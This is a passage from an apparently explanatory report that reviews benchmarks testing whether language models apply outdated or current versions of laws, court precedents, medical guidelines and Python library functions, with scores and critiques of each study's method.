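The judgments date from 2022 to 2024. Half of them cite older statutes, such as the Contract Law, and half cite the Code. The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and must list the legal provisions that apply. The instructions don't mention dates or versions. The answer key is the list of provisions the court cited.

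Let *y*ᵢ be the version of provision *i* that the court cited and *ŷ*ᵢ the version that the model cited, with −1 for a provision that doesn't appear. The score is:

score = (number of provisions where *ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ ≠ −1) / (number of provisions where *y*ᵢ ≠ −1 or *ŷ*ᵢ ≠ −1)

Suppose the court in the guarantee case cites a provision of the Contract Law on repaying loans and a provision of the Guarantee Law on unclear guarantees. A model cites the same Contract Law provision, the Code's provision on unclear guarantees and an irrelevant provision on torts. The two lists contain four different provisions and share one, so the score is 1/4. If the model had cited both old provisions and the one on torts, it would have scored 2/3 despite choosing the right version every time. A model that cited only the Code would score zero.

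Irrelevant provisions lower the score, so the score isn't the share of versions a model gets right. Huang and colleagues therefore classified the errors separately. Each law the model missed counts as 1 divided by the number of laws the case requires, which stops cases with long lists of citations from dominating. The guarantee case requires two laws, so citing the Code on guarantees adds 1/2 to the total for new-rule errors, while the irrelevant provision on torts adds nothing.

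### Scores before and after the Code

Nine models took the test, at high reasoning settings where available. Each answered four random samples of 100 cases from each half. All nine scored above 0.70 on cases under the Code and below 0.25 on cases under older law. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the smallest gap, with 0.701 against 0.237, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest, with 0.820 against 0.014. Legal specialization didn't help much. LegalOne-8B, a small model built for legal work, scored 0.800 against 0.093.

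Depending on the model, new-rule errors made up 69% to 94% of all weighted errors, and old-rule errors made up at most 14%. In the remaining errors, the model cited no version of the required law.

A rough calculation suggests that the dates in a case had little effect on these models' choices. Suppose a model picks the new version of any provision with a fixed probability *p*, whatever the facts. If it never cites an irrelevant provision or misses a relevant one, its expected score is *p* on new-law cases and 1 − *p* on old-law cases, for a total of 1. Other mistakes can only lower the total. A total clearly above 1 would therefore show that a model's choice of version depends on the case. None of the nine models reached 1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest total, 0.978, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.834. Irrelevant citations could have lowered the totals enough to mask some sensitivity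 to dates, but a fixed preference for the Code would be enough to produce these scores.

Some newer models do better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.410 on old-law cases and 0.682 on new-law cases at medium effort, a total of 1.09, so it must have taken some account of the facts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.323 and 0.717 at its maximum setting. But every newer configuration that Huang and colleagues tested still scored higher on new-law cases, and some of the gains on old-law cases came with losses on new-law cases. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.029 on old-law cases and 0.803 on new-law cases. At its second-highest effort setting, it scored 0.360 and 0.614.

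The answer key is imperfect. Two legally trained members of the team checked about 1% of the judgments for errors in the extracted text, but not for errors by the court. Courts may also disagree about the exceptions, so similar facts can have different labels. The resulting noise could hardly produce gaps of 0.46 to 0.81. The penalty for irrelevant provisions applies to both halves of the benchmark, so it could hardly produce them either.

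A more serious limitation is that the score depends on citations, not outcomes. The Code kept much of the older statutes' content, so a model can cite the wrong version and still reach the right result, as with the Thai amendments that changed only the wording. In the guarantee case, the version applied determines who wins, but TALD-Bench can't show how many of its cases are like that.

### What the models knew

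Huang and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions to test whether the models chose the new law because they had forgotten the old law or never learned it.

Each of the 50 questions in the first set gives the text of one provision, and the model has to say whether it comes from the Code or from the statute the Code replaced. Legal experts chose provisions whose substance had changed. The old Succession Law, for example, let grandchildren inherit from a grandparent in place of a parent who had died first, and the Code extended this to nieces and nephews inheriting from an aunt or uncle. The models got 88% to 100% right, where guessing would give 50%.

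The other set has 16 questions about the Supreme People's Court's rules. Each gives the dates of the relevant events and asks whether the Code or the earlier law applies. All the models got more than 80% right, and several got about 90% or more. These questions are much easier than a real case, because the prompt names the court's rules and asks the model to recall them. But a model that can state the rule when asked has learned it, so a score of 0.014 on cases that depend on the rule must have some other cause.

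Recognizing a provision is also easier than recalling it. In *CLAW*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested recall on all 306 Chinese national statutes, in 424 dated versions. They gave ten models passages from the statutes, named the version each came from, and asked for the article number. The best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, was right 58.8% of the time, followed by two DeepSeek models at about 56%. OpenAI's models did far worse, and its o1 model often declined to answer. When asked to recite provisions word for word, Doubao got roughly one character in eleven wrong.

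These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may recall more. Imperfect recall probably lowers scores somewhat on TALD-Bench, where a model has to name the old provisions without seeing them. But it can't be the main cause of the failures, because several models' scores on old-law cases rose severalfold after a reminder that contained no old provisions.

### More reasoning and a reminder

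Giving a model more time to reason did little on its own. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.014 and 0.026 on old-law cases across its effort settings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 0.131 and 0.146. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.021 without reasoning to 0.237 at high effort, but two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models got worse. The 30B version fell from 0.292 without reasoning, the best old-law score of any of the nine models, to 0.020 with it. The version without reasoning was not tested on both halves, so it may cite older statutes more often regardless of the facts.

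The researchers then tried two hints in the system instruction. In the weak hint, they asked the model to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity, but gave no rule for choosing a version. In the strong hint, they added that laws are generally not retroactive, that the timing of the facts may require the old law, and that there are exceptions. The table gives scores on old-law cases.

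| Model | Reasoning | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Maximum | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 0.131 | 0.503 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5.4 | Low | 0.082 | 0.444 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| GLM-4.7 | On | 0.080 | 0.337 | 0.435 |
| Qwen3-235B | On | 0.148 | 0.330 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-80B | On | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
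| Qwen3-30B | On | 0.020 | 0.350 | 0.395 |
| LegalOne-8B | On | 0.093 | 0.280 | 0.298 |

For most models, the weak hint produced nearly all the improvement, and the legal rules in the strong hint added little. The hints' effect also depended on reasoning. With reasoning off, no model reached 0.2 under the strong hint, and Qwen3-30B fell from 0.292 to 0.164.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception. Even with the strong hint, it scored lower than GPT-5.4 did at high effort without a hint. Its results also varied a good deal between samples, with strong-hint scores of about 0.15 and standard errors above 0.08 at medium and high effort, so the hint may have worked in some samples and hardly at all in others. The knowledge tests don't explain these results. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, scored about 0.3 without a hint.

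Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can choose the right version of the law but don't do so by default. To support this, they compared old-law scores with published results on three general reasoning tests. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.19 without a hint and 0.46 to 0.76 with the strong hint. This pattern fits their conclusion, but the correlations are based on at most 13 configurations of seven models.

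The hint experiment used only old-law cases, so a hint could have raised the scores just by making the models cite old law more often, whether or not it governed. Most of the results are close to what this would produce. If GLM-4.7 chose between the two versions at random but was otherwise as accurate as before, it would score about half the total of its two scores without a hint, or 0.43. With the strong hint it scored 0.435. The same calculation gives 0.42 for DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 0.436, and 0.39 for Qwen3-30B, which scored 0.395. Only Qwen3-80B clearly beat its random-choice figure, with 0.512 against 0.41. The hints did weaken the preference for the Code, but we won't know whether they also made the models better at telling old-law cases from new-law ones until someone tests the hints on both.

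A further experiment looked at the models' uncertainty. Whenever a model's written reasoning mentioned a law or its effective dates, the researchers measured the entropy of its next word:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible word. If two words are equally likely, *H* is 0.69, and if their probabilities are 90% and 10%, *H* is 0.33. In all four models that Huang and colleagues tested this way, both hints raised the average entropy along with the score. For Qwen3-30B, the strong hint raised average entropy from 0.315 to 0.462, roughly the change from a 90/10 split to an 83/17 split. The increase could mean that the models normally settle on the Code too quickly and the hints make them reconsider, but it could equally well mean that the hints merely led the models to write different sentences about the law. Huang and colleagues do not treat entropy as proof.

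The scores can also be unstable. The entropy runs used local copies of the Qwen models with the same prompts and settings, but under the weak hint Qwen3-235B scored 0.524 locally and 0.330 through the online service, so differences of a few hundredths between models in the table mean little.

### Korean cases with the change described

Models get more help in *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), a set of Korean legal questions. Each of its 100 questions on timing starts with a summary of a real judgment and a description of a legal change. The model must then choose from four options for when the act and the trial would have to take place for a court to reach a similar conclusion. One option, for example, is an act before the change and a trial after it. The original judgment follows the old rule in some questions and the new rule in others. Only eight questions concern amended statutes.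 The rest involve laws that lost their validity on constitutional grounds or courts that changed their own precedents.

The prompt describes the change, so the model doesn't have to remember it, but the gap still appeared. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 5.3% of the pre-change questions right and 60.0% of the post-change ones. Llama 3.3 70B got none of the pre-change questions right and 62% of the post-change ones. Guessing would get 25% right, so something was steering these models away from the right answer on the pre-change questions, beyond any confusion about the older rule.

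Something other than a preference for new rules may explain these errors, though. Jung and colleagues point out that the pre-change questions are harder, because the answer can depend on both the date of the act and the date of the trial. For example, if someone commits an act before a constitutional ruling and stands trial after it, the court may dismiss the prosecution instead of convicting or acquitting. A model that takes a shortcut on such questions could repeatedly pick the same wrong option. The researchers also mention shuffling the answer options only for a different task, so the position of the right answer might have affected the results.

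More reasoning helped a great deal here. The table shows accuracy on the two kinds of question.

| Model | Reasoning | Pre-change | Post-change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 0.053 | 0.600 |
| GPT-5 | Low | 0.427 | 0.747 |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 0.500 | 0.747 |
| GPT-5 | High | 0.493 | 0.767 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Minimal | 0.200 | 0.727 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | 0.720 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3-30B | Off | 0.060 | 0.560 |
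| Qwen3-30B | On | 0.480 | 0.580 |

Scores rose in both columns, so the models didn't simply switch from applying one rule to applying the other. Most of GPT-5's improvement came between minimal and low effort, and high effort was no better than medium on pre-change questions.

Qwen3-30B was tested on both benchmarks, and reasoning had opposite effects. On the Korean questions, reasoning raised its pre-change accuracy from 0.060 to 0.480. On the Chinese cases without a hint, it lowered the old-law score from 0.292 to 0.020. The most likely reason is that every Korean question is explicitly about timing, while the Chinese prompt only asks which provisions apply. A model can reason about who owes what to whom without considering which statute was in force when the debt arose. When the Chinese prompt included a hint, reasoning helped there too.

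### Which explanation fits

The models cited the Guarantee Law and the Contract Law far too rarely, even though both are older than the Civil Code. Age alone therefore can't be the general explanation for why models prefer older versions of rules.

The remaining explanations are attestation and the law in force at the cutoff. The Code took effect in January 2021, long before these models finished training, and attracted wide attention. China Daily noted in *Civil code compliant judicial interpretation on contracts takes effect* (2023) that it was the first law since 1949 to be called a "code". Chinese courts publish millions of judgments a year, and since 2021 a large share of the civil ones must cite it. Both explanations therefore predict that models will default to the Code if it has more training text than the statutes it replaced. This condition is plausible but unmeasured, and the older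 statutes had decades of commentary and judgments of their own.

The strength of the preference slightly favors the cutoff explanation. Huang and colleagues didn't set the models to give only their most probable answer, so a model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would have cited the older statutes fairly often. If Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the facts, its two scores would imply that it chose the Code about 98% of the time, which is more than the Code's plausible share of all Chinese writing on civil law. But the Code's share of texts that resemble the prompt, such as recent legal advice, may be what matters, and the Code could well dominate those. Later training might also reward answers that cite current law. Huang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may contribute to the bias, but they didn't test this.

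In *CLAW*, by contrast, Xu and colleagues report that when models gave the wrong version of a law, it was often an outdated one. Asked for part of an article of the Civil Procedure Law as of June 2017, DeepSeek-R1 recited text from a much older version. Searching the web didn't prevent such mistakes. When DeepSeek-R1 had to find Article 82 of the Securities Law as it stood in August 2014, it identified its source as dating from 1998, inferred that the text was probably unchanged and gave the 1998 version. But a 2005 revision had moved that text to Article 89. Asked about the 2014 revision of the Administrative Litigation Law, Doubao-1.5-Pro similarly returned Article 11 of the 1989 version.

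A preference for the law in force at the training cutoff would not produce these errors. The amount of training text about each rule might, because a lot of text cites an article number that stood for many years. However, Xu and colleagues give only a few examples and don't count how many errors use the old law and how many use the new. Reciting a numbered article is also a different task from choosing the law for a dispute. The examples show that old-rule errors still happen in Chinese law, but not how common they are.

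TALD-Bench covers only one transition, and it is an unusual one. Most amendments change a section or two and keep the statute's name, so a model has no famous new title to cite. A recent revision that little has been written about would better separate the two surviving explanations. China's revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, would be a good test. The Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院关于适用《中华人民共和国公司法》时间效力的若干规定* (2024), its rules on when that law applies, again make the earlier law the default for earlier events, with a list of exceptions. A model whose training data ends in late 2024 would have seen only a few months of cases under the revised law. If it still applied that law to events from 2022, attestation would be an unlikely explanation. Applying the old law to events from 2025 would be evidence against the cutoff explanation.

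## Overruled precedents, reversed medical findings and wartime court decisions

China's Civil Code replaced several statutes on one well-known date. Most rule changes are less conspicuous, such as when a court overrules one precedent or a medical body revises one recommendation. Researchers often study these changes by comparing a model's accuracy on older and newer material. These comparisons are easy to misread because a model can do worse on recent material without applying an old rule.

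Suppose a model correctly predicts the outcome of 70% of court cases. A war then brings new kinds of dispute, which make up 40 of every 100 cases, and on these the model can only guess between three outcomes. It gets 42 of the 60 ordinary cases right and about 13 of the 40 new ones, so its accuracy falls to 55%. This is *drift*, a fall in accuracy as the material moves away from what the model learned. It isn't a *preference* for old rules, since the new disputes had no old rule to apply. A test shows a preference only if it offers both an old answer and a new one, and the model chooses the old one more often than ordinary error would explain.

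In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used an early benchmark, FreshBench, to infer from accuracy whether a model leans toward older information (*nostalgia bias*) or newer information (*neophilia bias*). They asked forecasting questions, such as which range Joe Biden's approval rating would fall into on a given day. For each of 30 models, they compared accuracy on questions from the 20 months before the model's release with accuracy on questions from three earlier periods. They counted higher accuracy on the earlier questions as nostalgia and lower accuracy as neophilia.

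Nostalgia was far more common, but a few models showed neophilia. Mistral-7B showed both, depending on the period, which Zhu and colleagues attributed to chance. That is reasonable, since 90 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce four or five neophilia results by chance. But the nostalgia results don't establish a preference either, because the older questions may have been easier or better covered in the training data. No model in this test chose an outdated answer over a current one.

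### Citing overruled cases

A court overrules a precedent when it declares that courts should no longer follow it. In 2026, Swidey, of Third Wave Systems, asked Grok-3, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the same legal questions and collected 805 citations from their answers. Of these, 441 matched real cases in CourtListener, a database of American court opinions. Thirty of the matched citations (6.8%) were to cases that courts had since overruled, vacated or otherwise undermined. The rate ranged from 5.8% to 7.9% across the four models and was 6.1% in a separate test of the more capable Claude Opus 4.7.

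Models from two different families checked each case by classifying how later opinions had treated it. The 6.8% excludes another 17 citations on which the models disagreed. Swidey tested the method on 64 Supreme Court decisions known to have been overruled. The first stage caught 96.9% of them, and the full procedure confirmed or flagged all 64.

The method rarely misses an overruled case, but this trial can't show how often it wrongly flags a valid one. If it wrongly flagged 3% of valid cases, about 12 of the 30 would be false alarms. Classifying how a later court treated a case is hard enough to have its own benchmark. Demir and Canbaz (2026) test models on 239 expert-labeled citations in *Validate Your Authority*. They consider plain accuracy inadequate, so they propose a score based on the severity of errors.

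Three of the four models cited undermined cases more often than invented ones. Grok-3 invented no cases but had the highest rate of undermined ones. Swidey argues that undermined cases are the greater malpractice risk, because a lawyer who looks one up will find that it exists.

The 6.8% figure doesn't show the models' default, because most precedents are never overruled and a model can't make this mistake about them. The models chose the undermined case about two times in three if a tenth of the citations concerned points on which the courts had reversed themselves, but only about one time in seven if half did. The check also covers only a case's status, not the model's reason for citing it, and a lawyer may properly cite an overruled case to explain how the law changed.

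How often a case appears in the training data could well contribute to these errors, since a landmark case has been cited for decades by the time a court overrules it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gave 92 prompts for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had over 500 citations, compared with 105 for GPT-4o. A model that favors heavily cited cases will tend to cite an overruled landmark rather than the decision that replaced it, and newer models may do so less. Neither study tested this directly.

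A model can miss an overruling even when the overruling opinion is in its prompt. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases, giving them the full text of the later opinion. When asked which cases the opinion overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete answer 73% of the time and GPT-5 did so 71% of the time. When asked directly whether the later case overruled the earlier one, GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and wrongly answered no in 55 cases. Gemini was right only 42% of the time and answered "unknown" 131 times. Both models were always right when asked whether the earlier case overruled the later one, but the dates alone are enough to answer that.

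GPT-5 identified 82% of the overrulings since 1954 but 35% of those before 1882. The early group has only 17 pairs, and Gemini's gap was much smaller, at 75% against 65%. Zhang and colleagues call this a temporal bias and attribute it partly to archaic legal language. This report classifies it as drift because the test never asks a model to choose between two precedents. Still, a model that misses an overruling when reading the opinion might well apply the old case.

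### Medical verdicts that changed

*Facts Fade Fast* comes closer to testing preference because it has an earlier and a later answer to the same medical question. Both answers come from Cochrane, an organization that pools the available studies on a question in systematic reviews and updates many of these reviews as new evidence appears. The researchers collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 items.

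Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict changed on 512 of them. These 512 form a second dataset, MedChangeQA, whose verdicts two annotators checked by hand. One question is whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria in areas where it is endemic. The 2006 review found very little evidence either way, and the 2019 review found the drugs beneficial.

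The models' scores are in *macro-F1*, which gives every possible answer equal weight. For each answer, precision (*P*) is the share of the model's uses of it that are correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of the questions with that correct answer on which the model gives it. They combine as:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, here multiplied by 100. Suppose the questions are split equally between the three verdicts, and a model answers "supported" every time. For that verdict, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.5. The other two verdicts score zero, so macro-F1 is 16.7, although the model gets a third of the questions right.

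Eight models, most of them released in 2024, scored between 36.5 and 45.7 on the full dataset. Every model did worse on the 512 changed questions, where scores against the latest verdicts ranged from 26.0 to 35.3. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 42.9 to 31.1. The unchanged questions have no separate score, but they make up most of the full dataset.

The models gave the earlier verdict on 32.0% to 40.6% of the changed questions. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would give the earlier one a third of the time. "Not enough information" was the earlier verdict on 237 of the 512 questions and the latest on 160, so a model that always gave this answer would match the earlier verdict 46% of the time and the latest 31% of the time. A cautious model that often gives this answer can therefore appear to rely on outdated findings.

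The researchers also scored the same answers against both the earlier and the latest verdicts. Six models' answers fitted the earlier verdicts better, by 0.2 to 4.8 points, while those of Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 fitted the latest ones better, by 7.4 and 3.9 points. The paper concludes that all eight models consistently rely on outdated knowledge, a stronger claim than these numbers support. OLMo 2 also doesn't fit the attestation explanation well, because its training data mentions the older reviews more often but its answers fitted the latest verdicts better.

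Some answers look like errors from relying on an outdated review. Mistral's answer on probiotics was that they reduce the risk of a serious bowel disease in very premature babies. It cited a 2014 Cochrane review, although more trials were needed according to the 2023 update. The paper also presents Llama's answer to the malaria question as outdated, but that answer, "refuted", was wrong under both reviews.

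### Revised clinical guidelines

A better way to detect a preference for outdated answers is to include wrong answers that were never correct. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with 721 multiple-choice questions on revised guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible distractors and "I don't know". If a model's errors had nothing to do with the old guideline, it would choose the outdated option about as often as either distractor.

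GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and the two distractors 2.9% combined. It chose the outdated option about ten times as often as the average distractor. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was between three and four. Part of this gap may arise because advice that doctors once followed is more plausible than an invented alternative, but the gap is still good evidence of errors from following old rules. All 14 models nevertheless chose the current recommendation roughly two to six times as often as the outdated one.

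Each question names the year of the guideline, so Guan and colleagues could make the outdated option correct by substituting the year of the earlier guideline. Accuracy on these historical questions was 25% to 54% of accuracy on the current ones. In a separate run, GPT-4.1 scored 78.1% on current questions and 27.4% on historical ones, and GPT-5 scored 79.7% and 37.7%. As with the Chinese cases, if a model ignored the date, its two scores would add up to at most 100. GPT-4.1's scores add up to 105.5 and GPT-5's to 117.4, so GPT-4.1 seems to have taken little account of the year and GPT-5 somewhat more. A search tool raised GPT-5's scores to 85.3% and 51.9%, but another tool lowered its score on current questions.

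The researchers also asked five models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations as of every year from 2000 to 2026. Most of the answers were inconsistent, but all five models were more likely to endorse only the new recommendation in every year than to endorse only the old one.

These results contradict the idea that models generally prefer the older version, but they are less clear about the other two explanations. Accuracy on current recommendations declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training data, which would favor attestation over the cutoff explanation. However, they don't break down the wrong answers by year, so the decline could come from more old-rule errors, or it could be drift, with more distractors and "I don't know" answers.

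In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Google researchers Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested models on very recent revisions. They compared the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, and wrote 630 patient scenarios based on the differences. They then asked seven Gemini models for open-ended management plans. On average, 70.9% of the plans followed the new guidance. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and giving the models the revised text raised it by 15.0.

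The researchers say the models often fell back on superseded advice, but the score counts any clinically relevant departure from the new guidance, whatever the cause. A more informative result is that every model scored much lower when given the superseded edition than when unaided, so the models can't have been following that edition consistently on their own. Some of the new advice may already have been in their training data, since reference works often adopt recommendations that others have published.

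When models are given both versions of a rule, most of their failures come from recognizing the change but not fully incorporating it, rather than from applying the old rule. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of its answers but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the figures were 90.8% and 58.5%.

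Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers and didn't fully incorporate the revision in 41.5%, so outdated content explains at most one in seven of the incomplete answers. The model more often left out a condition, misstated the strength of a recommendation or applied it to the wrong patients. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% but barely changed the share of complete answers. Many of the omissions matter to patients. Two clinicians judged 144 of 300 answers incomplete, and 61 of those clinically incorrect.

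### Ukrainian courts before and during the war

Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured drift on a much larger scale, using about 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial court decisions. They fall into three periods: before the war (2008–2013), from the annexation of Crimea to the eve of the full-scale invasion (2014–2021), and since the invasion (2022–2026). Ovcharov trained small language models on one period at a time and tested each on all three. Given the facts of a case, a model predicts whether the court granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it. The table gives macro-F1 for the larger general-purpose model, XLM-R Large.

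| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| 2014–2021 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

The model trained on pre-war decisions scored 68.2 on decisions from that period and 41.0 on decisions from the full-scale invasion, a drop of 27.2 points. Its outdated training explains only part of the drop, because the recent cases are harder to predict even for a model trained on them. That model scored 59.1 on the recent cases, 9.1 points below the pre-war model's score on pre-war cases. The other 18.1 points are the gap between the two models on the recent cases.

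Training on recent decisions did not lower scores on old ones. The model trained on decisions from 2022–2026 scored 68.6 on pre-war cases, slightly above the model trained on pre-war decisions. Ovcharov suggests the asymmetry arises because legal language is additive. New provisions join the old ones and courts continue to cite both, so a model trained on recent decisions also learns about older law. This is plausible, but some of the examples, new criminal charges such as collaboration, can't have directly affected these results because the dataset contains no criminal cases.

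Criminal cases may have mattered in an earlier experiment. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026), a simple classifier based on word frequencies lost 27.9 points between the same periods. That dataset included criminal cases, and the war had brought a surge in prosecutions for desertion and draft evasion. Training data from before 2014 would contain few of these, which is enough to lower the classifier's accuracy even if it never applies a repealed rule.

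The same problem limits what the main experiment can show about defaults. The models predict an outcome without naming a rule, so when a model wrongly predicts that the court will dismiss a claim, the error might reflect an old rule, an unfamiliar kind of dispute or a change in how judges write up the facts. Testing whether a model prefers the old rule would require items that separate these explanations.

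Ovcharov also trained models on the three periods in sequence. In date order, XLM-R Large's score on the most recent cases rose from 41.6 after the first stage to 60.6 after the last, and its score on pre-war cases rose by 1.8 points. In reverse order, its score on the most recent cases fell from 62.1 to 49.9. These figures come from two runs in date order and only one in reverse.

Ovcharov recommends retraining in date order as new decisions arrive. The gain over training on recent decisions alone is modest, since that model already scored 59.1 on recent cases and 68.6 on pre-war ones. Training in reverse order gives stronger evidence that a model's latest training can displace what it learned before, even when the displaced material is newer. This matters most to someone who updates a small classifier every year. The result doesn't show how a large language model behaves by default, because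 its training normally mixes the periods.

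## Python libraries: deprecated functions and wrong versions

Software rules have version numbers, and a researcher can often check whether a model followed the right version by running the code it wrote. Programmers build on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. Each release of a library can add, change or remove functions, and a project usually *pins* its libraries by listing the exact releases it needs. The pinned release is the governing version, however old it is.

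PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, has had three names for the function that solves least-squares problems, such as fitting a line to scattered points. The original was `torch.gels`. In August 2019, version 1.2 deprecated it in favor of `torch.lstsq`, and in June 2021, version 1.9 deprecated that in favor of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A deprecated function usually keeps working until the maintainers remove it, so a call to `torch.lstsq` is correct under version 1.8, discouraged under version 1.9 and an error in any release that no longer has the function.

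### How surrounding code steers a model

*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how often models write deprecated functions. The study used seven models, including CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, that are now long out of date, but it still clearly shows how much the surrounding code affects a model's choice. The researchers listed 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries, then searched public repositories for code that called either function in a pair. They cut each piece of code off just before the call and had the models write the next line. Of the 28,125 prompts, 9,022 came from code that had originally called the deprecated function and 19,103 from code that had called the replacement.

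In most cases, the models called neither function. The *deprecated usage rate* leaves those cases out:

deprecated usage rate = deprecated calls / (deprecated calls + replacement calls)

Across all prompts, the rate ranged from about 25% to 38%, depending on the model. But it was 70% to 90% in outdated code and only 9% to 18% in current code. CodeLlama's overall rate of 34.2% combines two very different figures:

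| Surrounding code | Prompts | Calls to either function | Deprecated calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 9,022 | 1,949 (21.6% of prompts) | 1,693 (86.9% of calls) |
| Current | 19,103 | 4,642 (24.3% of prompts) | 562 (12.1% of calls) |
| Both | 28,125 | 6,591 | 2,255 (34.2% of calls) |

With equal numbers of prompts from each group, the overall rate would have been:

(0.216 × 0.869 + 0.243 × 0.121) / (0.216 + 0.243) = 0.47

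So the overall rate depends on how many examples of each kind the search happened to find. A developer maintaining an old project would see a much higher rate than one starting a new project.

The rate also doesn't measure errors, because a project on PyTorch 1.8 may need the old function, and the researchers didn't record which release each project had pinned. A more useful comparison is how often the models departed from the original code in each direction, which the table gives as a percentage of calls to either function.

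| Model | Replacement in outdated code | Deprecated function in current code |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350m | 22.3 | 9.0 |
| CodeGen-2b | 10.4 | 11.3 |
| CodeGen-6b | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-1.3b | 30.3 | 11.6 |
| StarCoder2-3b | 20.6 | 17.0 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.3 | 17.8 |

The right-hand column is larger for three models and smaller for four, and most of the differences are slight, so the results don't show a general preference for older functions. The models mostly continued in the style of the code they were given. Some of them may have seen the original code in training and remembered the next line. The code can also reveal the version directly. In one example from the paper, the function begins by checking that PyTorch is at least version 1.9.0.

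Deprecated usage was around or below 20% for NumPy, scikit-learn and TensorFlow, but 50% to 70% for PyTorch. Wang and colleagues point out that PyTorch 1.9 moved many functions into `torch.linalg` without changing their parameters, so the code around a call looks the same before and after the change and doesn't show which version to use. About 42% of the PyTorch prompts came from outdated code, so a model that always matched the surrounding code would have had about the same rate of deprecated usage. The higher actual rates suggest that the models favored the old functions when the context didn't help, possibly because the functions were older or because the training data still contained more code that used them.

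The researchers also tested software that swapped in the replacement as soon as a model wrote the name of a deprecated function, then let the model finish the line. This fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls from the open models. The method requires a list of replacements, though, and it would break working code in a project pinned to an old release. Other researchers have put update notes in the prompt or trained models to unlearn deprecated functions.

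### LibEvoBench: 29 releases of three libraries

In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of the unknown release by using only projects that pin an exact one. Their benchmark covers ten releases each of PyTorch and NumPy and nine of SciPy, a library for scientific computing. For each release, they used the official documentation and inspected the installed library to record which public functions existed and which parameters each took. They call a function *stable* if it stayed the same in every covered release, and *evolving* if the maintainers added, removed or changed it during that period. Between 33% and 71% of each library's functions were evolving.

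The benchmark has about 124,000 questions of three kinds:

- **API calling.** The model fills in a missing function call in real code. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a library offers.) The prompt contains the code alone, the code with a description of the function, or the code with both the description and the pinned version. The description omits the function's name. In a fourth variant, the prompt gives the name and version, and the model only has to supply the parameters.
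- **API identification.** The model reads a description and names the function.
- **Signature recall.** The model receives a function's name and a library version, and lists every parameter from memory.

Cipollone and colleagues tested thirteen models without tools and without letting them reason before answering. They chose this setup because even a coding agent writes most function calls this way, and looks something up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. The table shows average scores out of 100 for six of the models.

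| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 |
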